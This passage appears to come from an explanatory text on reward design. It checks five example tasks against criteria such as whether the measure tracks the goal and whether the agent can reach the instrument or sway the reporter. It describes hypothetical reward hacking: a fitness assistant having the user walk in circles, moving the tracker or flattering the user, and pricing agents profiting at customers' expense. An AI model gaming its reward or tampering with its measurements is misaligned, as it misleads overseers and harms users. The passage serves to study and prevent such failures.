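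Whether profit passes the first check depends on whose objective the designer has in mind. The reward produced what the sellers would want, but it left out the customers' losses. Those losses are also hard to notice, because a price tag doesn't show what the price would have been under competition. Calvano and colleagues could calculate that price because they had designed the market. The sellers have the authority to change the reward, but they profit from leaving it alone.

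### Five tasks compared

The fitness assistant fails the first check because it could earn its reward by having the user walk in circles around the kitchen. It fails the second because it could move the tracker or flatter the user. Its proposed reward also leaves out injuries. But heart rate and sleep change within weeks, so its results come soon enough.

The carbon-dioxide agent could not tell from the concentration in the atmosphere whether its project had worked. Lowering that concentration by one part per million means removing nearly 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a project that avoids a million tonnes lowers it by about 0.0001 parts per million. The seasons alone move the reading in Hawaii by about 6 parts per million.

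The marks depend on both the measure and what the agent is allowed to do. If the fitness assistant could only choose among twenty exercises that a doctor had approved for the user, the doctor's list would limit most of the side effects. The marks for forecasting below apply only to training on past events, where nobody acts on the forecasts and the researchers can revise the reward freely. A mark of "unknown" is a reason to run the test before training and shouldn't count as half a pass.

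| Check | Forecasting past events | Data-centre cooling | Pricing for profit | Fitness assistant | Carbon-dioxide agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure follows the objective under strong search | Pass, if training doesn't distort the score | Pass so far, within the limits | Pass for sellers, fail for customers | Fail | Fail |
| Agent can't reach the instrument or sway the reporter | Pass | Unknown | Unknown | Fail | Unknown |
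| Side effects have a measure or a limit | Pass | Pass for heat, unknown for water | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Results arrive soon enough | Pass | Pass | Pass in simulation, unknown in shops | Pass | Fail |
| Harm shows while someone can undo it | Pass | Pass | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Someone with nothing to gain can change the reward | Pass | Pass | Fail | Unknown | Unknown |
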